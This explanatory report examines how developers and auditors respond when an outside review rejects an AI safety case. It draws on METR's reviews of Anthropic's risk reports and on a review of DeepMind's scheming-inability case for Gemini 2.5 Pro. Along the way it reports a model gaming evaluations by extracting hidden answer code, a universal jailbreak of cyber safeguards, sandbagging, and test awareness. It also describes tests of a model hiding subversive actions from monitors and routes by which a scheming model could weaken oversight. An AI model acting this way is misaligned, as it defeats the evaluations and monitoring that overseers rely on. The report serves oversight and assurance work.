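# Remedies when an independent audit rejects an AI developer's safety case

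## What a safety case is and what an auditor's refusal can mean

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out their reasons and evidence for believing that it is safe enough to use in a particular way. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, health services and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. AI developers adopted it late, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in the policies that govern their most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024.

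The developer writes the safety case. An auditor, an independent outside party that checks the developer's claims, may then read it, perhaps test the model, and decide not to confirm the conclusion. This refusal can mean several different things, and the sensible next step depends on which one the auditor meant.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template for a developer who wants to release a model and has to show that it will not help criminals break into computers. The top-level claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the model would give no real help to attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards off. The second is that it poses no risk of novel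 kinds of attack.

Suppose the developer's evidence is that the model failed most of a set of capture-the-flag exercises (security puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string). That result doesn't support the claim about conventional attackers on its own. The developer also needs to argue that a model which fails these puzzles would be no use to a real attacker. Feakins and colleagues find that the cyber template lacks this kind of argument for its claim about novel attacks, which rests directly on evidence.

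Even a small safety case has many parts, and doubt about any one of them weakens the main claim. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of the cyber case and calculated that being 95% sure of the claim the components jointly support requires being about 99.3% sure of each. If all seven have to hold and the doubts are independent, the confidences multiply, and 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the joint claim falls to around 70%. Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% is very hard to reach when a component involves a judgement about the future, though they allow that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than a single chain.

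The developer can also make a weaker claim. It is hard to be confident that a system poses "no cyber risk", but the developer may be able to claim with much more confidence that the probability of harm above a stated sum is no higher than a stated level.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A developer can remove a defeater by changing the safety case or by changing the system. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", which means treating the case as a document for rubber-stamping a decision. They complain that AI developers tend to write the case once the model exists and then argue that the model is safe because testing turned up nothing bad. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they base the case for flying mainly on decisions made throughout the design. If this criticism is right, some defects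 that an auditor finds in a finished case will come from how the developer built the model, and redrafting the case will not fix them.

### What an outside audit adds

Developers who want to release their system are badly placed to find flaws in their own argument that it is safe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, name confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as the problems that outside review can ease. In their own review, they tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

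The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes two jobs an auditor can do. (The Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers, so its report describes what those firms do or have considered doing.) In the first, called confirmation, the auditor works within the developer's own framework. This can mean re-running the developer's tests, checking whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, or tracing the reasoning from results to conclusion. In the cyber example, the auditor would ask whether capture-the-flag exercises measure offensive skill or only the ability to solve puzzles. In the second, robustness work, the auditor uses its own methods, which may include trying to break the safeguards.

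Reviewing the reasoning and running independent tests each have limits. A reviewer can catch a circular argument, or a developer who treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence, but documents describe safeguards as designed, and the running version may differ. A tester can produce a working attack, which is hard to dispute, but failing to produce one is weaker evidence, since even expert teams miss things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify companies' claims and also to evaluate their systems and practices against outside standards, with deep access to non-public information. It proposes grading audits by AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much the auditor had to take on the company's word.

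The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an "evaluation" as a particular test and an "assessment" as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. Only an assessment can end in the refusal of a safety case, because an evaluation produces a number or an observation, and somebody still has to judge what that result means for the claim.

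### Four outcomes that all look like rejection

**The auditor thinks the claim is false.** OpenAI reports that expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the cyber safeguards on its model GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many requests, and it worked across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The institute was testing safeguards, not ruling on a safety case. But if a developer had claimed that those safeguards would hold against an expert attacker, the claim would have been wrong, and better documentation would not have made it true. The developer would have to repair the safeguards, keep the system away from people able to mount such an attack, or give up the claim. After a repair, someone would have to attack the new version too, because the earlier results would not show whether the repair worked.

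**The auditor thinks the claim is unproven.** METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show it, in part because a survey about use of the model had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR based its own confidence on later evidence, including its own evaluations. Since METR thought the risk was low and objected to the evidence, withdrawing the model would have been a strange response. I would not call "unproven" a mild verdict in general, though.

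METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report to rely on. An auditor with no other evidence may have good reason to want a stop until it gets some.

An auditor can also accept a developer's conclusion while criticizing some of the support for it. In a separate review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) agreed with the company that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but called several of the supporting claims weak. Because METR accepted the conclusion, its review should not count as a refusal.

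**The auditor confirms the claim only within limits.** Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the part of that argument about stealth. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real deployment. The natural response is to narrow the claim to what the tests support, then ask whether it still justifies the intended use. Often it won't, and the developer must restrict the use or find more evidence.

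Assumptions can also limit a finding. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers raised METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading, but that confidence is justified only while the answers remain true. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. An acceptance is conditional when the auditor confirms a claim only within stated limits, or on the condition that the developer fixes listed defects by a deadline.

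**The auditor is unable to conclude.** In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. The model exploited flaws in the tests unusually often, in one case by extracting hidden source code with information about the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting those attempts as failures produced an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR regarded none of the three estimates as robust.

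Rewriting a safety case would not narrow a spread like that, and rerunning the same tests might not either. The auditor needs a better test or a different kind of evidence. Until then, readers may take "we found nothing" for a pass. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6. But the model's output showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further work.

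One audit can have several of these outcomes for different parts of the same case. It therefore makes more sense to match remedies to individual findings than to the refusal as a whole. A finding is a single defect that the auditor records with its severity.

### The possible responses

A developer facing a refusal has seven broad options, and will often need more than one.

- It can correct the document, which is enough when the fault lies only in the write-up: Anthropic's report, for instance, had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".
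- It can supply evidence that the auditor found missing, from new tests or from records it had not shared.
- It can narrow the claim until the existing evidence supports it.
- It can restrict the system, by adding safeguards, limiting who may use it, or accepting a hold, which is a stop on training, internal use or release until the finding is closed.
- It can appeal, asking someone other than the original auditor to reconsider.
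- It can seek a limited re-review, a second review confined to the failed parts of the case and whatever depends on them.
- It can have the whole audit repeated, which makes sense when the system has changed a great deal or the defect runs through the entire argument.

Repeating a review takes a lot of work. Six people spent about four person-months in total reviewing DeepMind's case, for a single round of comment on a published paper. A developer under commercial pressure will want something quicker, and an auditor has to judge whether that would settle the doubt.

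### Opinions and prohibitions

An auditor can give an opinion but cannot forbid a deployment, as a regulator (a public body with legal powers over the developer) can. When METR gave its view of the sabotage report, Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks, and METR counted the lack of major incidents during that time as part of its evidence. A refusal at that point could have embarrassed Anthropic, but METR had no power to withdraw the model. An auditor also does not always control what it publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared.

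Auditors mostly gain access to AI developers by invitation. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, when "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). California's attorney general needed no such agreement to sue the company that month over what he called a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but he has to persuade a court. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that assessments from the inside "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

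An auditor's opinion can still gain force from a law that makes the auditor's confirmation a condition of release, or from a contract that binds the company to wait for it. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would have a different kind of power. It could discipline an auditor by revoking its accreditation, but this would not affect the developer's model.

How much a refusal can accomplish under any particular arrangement comes down to five questions:

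1. Who may refuse? An auditor whom the developer selects and pays can refuse too, but has more to lose by it.
2. What stops meanwhile? If training, internal use and release all carry on, the developer loses little by taking its time.
3. Who chooses the fix? A developer left to choose may prefer to edit the document when the system needs changing.
4. Who checks the fix? The original auditor knows the defect best, while a newcomer has no earlier judgement to defend.
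5. Who hears a dispute? Brundage and colleagues would give companies structured opportunities to correct an auditor's factual errors. That lets a developer answer the auditor, but it is not an appeal, which requires somebody else to decide.

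## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explains why it thinks it should keep developing them. The first came out in February 2026. In its May review of the section on automated research, METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence. It listed its objections with a severity for each, so readers can see which Anthropic could remove by correcting the text and which would take more work.

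### Anthropic's argument

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on models that could carry out research and development by themselves. Such models might speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between countries. If they also had dangerous goals, they might cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic's top-level claim was that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low.

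Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it assumed that a model would automate AI research before fields such as weapons research. It considered the lack of full automation sufficient reason to judge the risk low.

This argument requires evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, but the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, scoring too high for them to show the limits of its abilities. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead.

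### The survey

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through long tasks). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% had to choose the same option. Even if all 16 people had chosen it and been right, the true chance could have been anywhere from zero to almost 50%, which falls far short of showing that a risk is very low.

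Five of the 16 participants chose a different answer at first. Three thought the replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR preferred to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

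One answer in 16 makes little difference to the evidence. The follow-up could have had a larger effect, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, and an employee may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

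The form may also have influenced people's answers. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", a level on Anthropic's scale of AI safety levels, and its opening line said that the survey was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could answer such a question well, however Anthropic phrased it. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

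### Why METR agreed anyway

METR also raised objections that a better survey would not have resolved. It thought AI research probably is an early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue the point and, ideally, support it with comparisons across fields. It also objected to using full automation as the threshold. If models ran every experiment and analysed every result while humans chose only the overall direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously, and the dangers Anthropic described could follow.

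METR therefore agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, marked itself "uncertain" on whether that was enough to make the risk low, and still agreed that the risk was very low. These judgements are consistent because METR had its own reasons for the last one, which did not depend on the 16 employees' survey answers. It had measured the model's time horizon and had early results from another test, MirrorCode. It also noted that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR counted that material as meaningful evidence of lower risk, though not enough by itself to show that the risk was very low.

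The evidence from months of public use exists only because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 first. It can reassure people about that model afterwards, but it could not have justified the release, and a developer will not have equivalent evidence when deciding whether to release its next model.

### METR's severity scale

METR sorts its objections into three grades:

- A **minor issue** is very unlikely to change the key conclusion.
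- A **significant issue** introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim or part of one, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion.
- A **critical issue** is likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR recorded no critical issues in the automated research section, partly because of what it had learned elsewhere. METR says that without this outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information. If the answers had not contained enough evidence against the risk, it would have reclassified some of the issues as critical, even though the survey would have been the same.

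If a contract had imposed a hold whenever the auditor found a critical issue, the hold would not have applied here on METR's scale. That seems the right result if the risk really was very low. But Anthropic would have avoided the hold because of evidence that METR and the public supplied after the release. A contract meant to make developers write sound safety cases would need a separate grade for the argument.

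### Two versions of the review

METR began the official review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with some of the evidence behind its claims. The team could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April.

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two finished versions of its review. METR assessed the Risk Report as it stood that day in the original, and assumed in the updated version that Anthropic would make certain corrections in response. The original contained nine objections, and the expected corrections removed two of them.

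| Objection | Severity | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic presented a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
| Anthropic left out "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements in the survey question | Minor | Removed |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early proxy | Significant | Kept |
| The lowest survey answer covered everything below 50% | Significant | Kept |
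| Staff may be poorly calibrated about AI's effect on their work | Significant | Kept |
| AI progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation | Significant | Kept |
| Following up with five respondents could bias their answers | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's title and wording could encourage answers that ruled out the higher level | Minor | Kept |
| The survey had only 16 responses | Minor | Kept |

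Anthropic could address both of the removed objections by editing a few words. Assuming those edits, METR had no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but METR's overall verdict did not change.

The remaining seven objections require more work. METR recommended that future surveys include an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people give any percentage. It also recommended that Anthropic question more staff, in more neutral language, and suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency or spending on AI research. Anthropic would need new arguments to address the gaps in the reasoning, and perhaps a more modest claim.

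It is unclear whether Anthropic made even the two small corrections. When METR published both versions on 8 May, it said only that it expected the public Risk Report to change. It promised another review if the revised text contained anything that materially affected its opinion, but it set no deadline for the corrections and did not say what it would do if Anthropic didn't make them. Financial auditors can report on the correction of a single weakness, but they do so after the company says the weakness is gone, whereas METR wrote its updated review before it had seen a correction.

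Publishing both versions still has an advantage, because the developer gets credit for fixing a defect without erasing the record of it. METR advised readers to consult the original version.

### Private evidence in the sabotage review

METR had already tried this format in March, on Anthropic's separate report about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) announced the public version on 10 February, and METR began its official review of the unredacted text the next day.

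This review moved faster, and Anthropic rewrote more of its report. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* records that the revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. First, Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training might also produce them. Second, it had not specified in testable form what abilities a model would need for sabotage. This time METR read the revised text before withdrawing its objections, but it could still only expect the public version to match.

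METR downgraded or dropped other objections because Anthropic showed it evidence that was not in the report. METR had recorded a significant issue about whether the tasks used in reinforcement learning might reward a model for seeking power. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic shared details of its automated scans of those tasks and of a human review. Some doubt remained because the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic had given those only a basic check by hand. METR had also wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning mentions cheating when the model cheats on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally does, and METR dropped the point.

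Anthropic privately told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Resolving an issue privately is quick, and sometimes it is the only option when the evidence is commercially sensitive. But it leaves a gap in the published safety case, and everyone except the auditor has to trust that the issue was resolved. In one instance, METR asked how well the model did on a test of rare, deliberate failures. Anthropic first answered in correspondence and then added information to the revised report, after which METR deleted the entry. Adding the information to the report seems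 better where confidentiality allows it.

METR's main objection remained that Opus 4.6 could probably tell that many of the alignment tests were artificial, in which case good behaviour on them would not be very informative. METR was still uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. Correspondence could not resolve this, because the experiments that might have done so did not exist yet. METR recommended measuring how often the model recognises a test and how this changes its behaviour, and fine-tuning models to see how well they can disguise their reasoning.

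### What METR could not do

Both reviews came after the release of Opus 4.6. By the time METR finished the second, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR pointed out that neither the section nor its review applied to that model.

Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing. It held a general veto over both reviews, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot, and a nondisclosure agreement let it redact sensitive information. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would have had reason to ask questions if a review had never appeared.

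It is hard to know how much an unused veto affects what a reviewer writes. METR was willing to call the evidence inadequate, which suggests that the effect was small here, but a reviewer with more to lose might have chosen a softer word. The terms have since improved for METR. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-like access in October, it said that it could require narrow redactions but not veto publication. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

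### Anthropic's rules on external review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, has been in force since July. In it, Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular public reviews of its Risk Reports by outside parties, but it commits to a review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

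Both conditions are narrow. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written about an earlier version of the policy, calls this "a very high bar". A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with it. Anthropic's leadership, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight duties at the company, decides whether a report meets that definition. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be far from automating research, so the policy did not require METR's spring reviews.

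Since the end of April, the Trust has also been able to request an external review whether or not the two conditions hold, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time.

When a full review takes place, reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. METR took 39 days to produce its first full draft on automated research. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have normally approved the report before it goes to the board, so the outside opinion will tend to arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board looks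 at a report, and that it may require this later.

Anthropic asks reviewers to state whether they disagree with any key claim, and why. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The policy has no rule for what follows a disagreement, so Anthropic is not committed to answering it, correcting the report or delaying a model while the dispute lasts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create. In a separate review about once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions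 were right.

In the same policy, Anthropic says the best arrangement for the industry as a whole is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate, but it has not given its own reviewers that power.

### The August report and METR's November review

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. It also reported signs that automated research was accelerating. It had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its Mythos models, but was not slowing development broadly.

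Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which was METR's main worry in March. METR's criticism may have had some influence on the text, but Anthropic could equally have added the limitation for its own reasons.

METR reviewed the automated research section again, this time with additional access to a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again reached a mixed verdict. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already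 crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

This is consistent, because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. But the disagreement is more awkward than the one about the missing survey answer, because Anthropic could not settle it by editing a sentence. It would have to show that the models fell short of the threshold, or accept that they might have crossed it and reconsider any decision that assumed they had not. METR published this opinion on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it applied to.

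## The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked almost entirely from a published paper, whereas METR could question Anthropic's staff and read private evidence. But the six reviewers went through the paper's argument claim by claim and noted which claim each objection affected, so it is possible to work out how much of the case an auditor would have to recheck after a repair.

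### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming is what safety engineers call an inability argument. It avoids the harder job of proving that the model's aims are good. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, the argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth (skill at acting without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running).
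2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind has two sets of tests for the second premise and only one has to succeed, which makes that premise easier to establish.

DeepMind supported the first premise mainly by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. For the second premise, it ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and then hide the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it.

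### The Assurance 2.0 method

Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, had developed its method with the computer scientist John Rushby. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) lay out a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. They want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true too. This often requires an extra "side claim". For example, if a developer argues that a system is safe because every listed hazard is under control, a side claim has to state that the list is complete, and the developer has to support that too.

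Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. A developer must respond to a defeater by changing the case or the system, refuting the defeater, or knowingly accepting the doubt that remains.

They also ask whether a piece of evidence can tell a true claim from a false one. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

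(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without stealth would fail DeepMind's tests 90% of the time and a model with stealth would fail them 30% of the time. The measure would be 0.5, so failure would be fairly good evidence that the model lacks stealth. But a stealthy model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that raised its failure rate to 80%, the measure would fall to about 0.06, and failure would be almost no evidence that the model lacks stealth. The reviewers considered figures like these too subjective to publish, so they graded the evidence in words.

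Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the paper separately, to avoid groupthink. Two of them then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. The team also drew up its own model of the system, traced routes to harm and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top-level claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

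The logic check identified 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named in its own paper. The reviewers praised that openness, but under Assurance 2.0, naming a defeater does not resolve it. DeepMind had called its defeaters important but said the case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

### Missing definitions and narrow tests

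DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. It had described severe harms in a separate paper as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold to judge the claim about harm, so they set their own of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

DeepMind also left the deployment unclear. Its term "internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind did not say which tools the model would have or who would watch it. The reviewers sketched a plausible deployed system with 11 components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human overseers. In their view, DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. This matters because the other components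 can make up for what the model lacks. For example, the model can learn where it is running from a prompt or a stored memory.

DeepMind gave an informal period of validity, which covered "immediate successors" within four months, but it named no measurable condition that would end the period sooner. The reviewers considered this omission a fundamental problem because developers are trying to build some of the abilities that would invalidate the case. The ability to plan and to understand other people's beliefs makes a model more useful but also helps it deceive.

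The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness. Nine of the 11 checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. A model might fail because it uses tools badly or gives up easily, even if it understands its situation. Most of the tests lasted a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over several.

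Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers found only the two described above particularly informative. One of the others gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, since models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers judged that the situational awareness results, like the stealth results, moderately supported a claim about the tests and weakly supported a claim about real deployment.

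### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind's first premise depends on the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram of the safety case cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only the comparison with employees. They offered two main counterexamples:

- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million.
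- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.

Neither incident involved exceptional stealth. People had access to a privileged route into live systems, and the ordinary checks failed.

If severe harm starts at $1 billion, as the reviewers define it, the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount, so it is not a counterexample under the same definition.

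Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with a model that does harm on purpose and hides its intentions. Nobody was trying to hide anything in these cases, so they are an imperfect guide to how much stealth a saboteur would need. Companies make so many software changes that a few go badly wrong by chance, but a saboteur would have to find a change that was both very damaging and innocent-looking.

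Still, a model that wanted to cause one large disruption might need only one such change to pass review, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that a very damaging change can pass. It would not matter much if people found the culprit the next day. The accidents are less informative about slower schemes, such as weakening a company's monitoring over several months so that a later model can exploit the gaps. A model attempting that would have to avoid suspicion many times. The reviewers reply that even then it might not need much stealth, because people could not reliably check all the code it produced. That is plausible, but it depends on how the company oversees its models, which DeepMind had not specified.

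The reviewers mention a third case, Société Générale, only in passing, although it seems closer to scheming than the other two. The French bank lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader deliberately concealed unauthorised positions. He arguably had top human-level stealth, but this is hard to settle because DeepMind did not define that term precisely either.

I think the counterexamples show that the premise is false as worded and unproven for the kind of model DeepMind had in mind. This puts the top-level claim in doubt, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

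### How far a defect spreads

Barrett and colleagues, who applied the same method to a cyber safety case in 2025, explain that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top-level claim. Claims elsewhere in the tree can keep their support. They generally advise developers to address the highest defeaters first, because a repair near the top may make the lower ones irrelevant.

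This rule assumes that each claim depends on everything beneath it, but DeepMind's safety case needed only one of its two branches. If the situational awareness tests proved useless, good stealth tests could still support the second premise.

That protection depends on the first premise, however, because showing that a model lacks one ability is enough only if severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers suggested that a stealthy model might find everything it needed to know in its prompt, and that a model with situational awareness might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough by itself, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and a weak test for either ability undermines the top-level claim. The reviewers recommended restructuring the argument in this way. They also described routes to harm that require neither ability,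 such as an engineer giving a coding agent too much access, which DeepMind's tests could not rule out whatever their results.

The two branches also share some weaknesses. Sandbagging could make both sets of tests unreliable, and DeepMind mainly tested the model without the rest of the system in both branches. A reviewer who rechecked only the failed branch could miss a problem that also affects the other one.

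The reviewers did not say what a second review should cover. The scopes below are this report's own analysis, based on where each defect occurs in the argument.

| Defect | How far it spreads | What a limited re-review must cover |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Every claim that uses the term; the raw test results stand | The definition, and whether harm on that scale requires stealth |
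| The deployment is unclear | Both premises | The system description, the actual oversight, and whether the tests resemble real use |
| The period of validity has no measurable limits | Later versions and successors | The conditions that end it, and how DeepMind would detect them |
| The situational awareness tests are too narrow | One branch, provided that harm requires both abilities | The new tests, their relevance to deployment, and any weakness shared with the stealth tests |
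| The premise about stealth lacks support | The top-level claim, and the standard for passing the stealth tests | The routes to harm, the evidence about oversight, the pass mark and the top-level claim |

DeepMind could supply the missing definition of severe harm in a sentence, but a reviewer would still need to check how it affects the safety case. If DeepMind set the threshold well above $2 billion, the CrowdStrike outage might no longer count as severe harm, and so would no longer be a counterexample. The safety case would then be compatible with a model that could cause another outage on that scale, and whoever approved the deployment would need to know that. If the threshold were $1 billion, the counterexample would stand and DeepMind would have to repair the premise.

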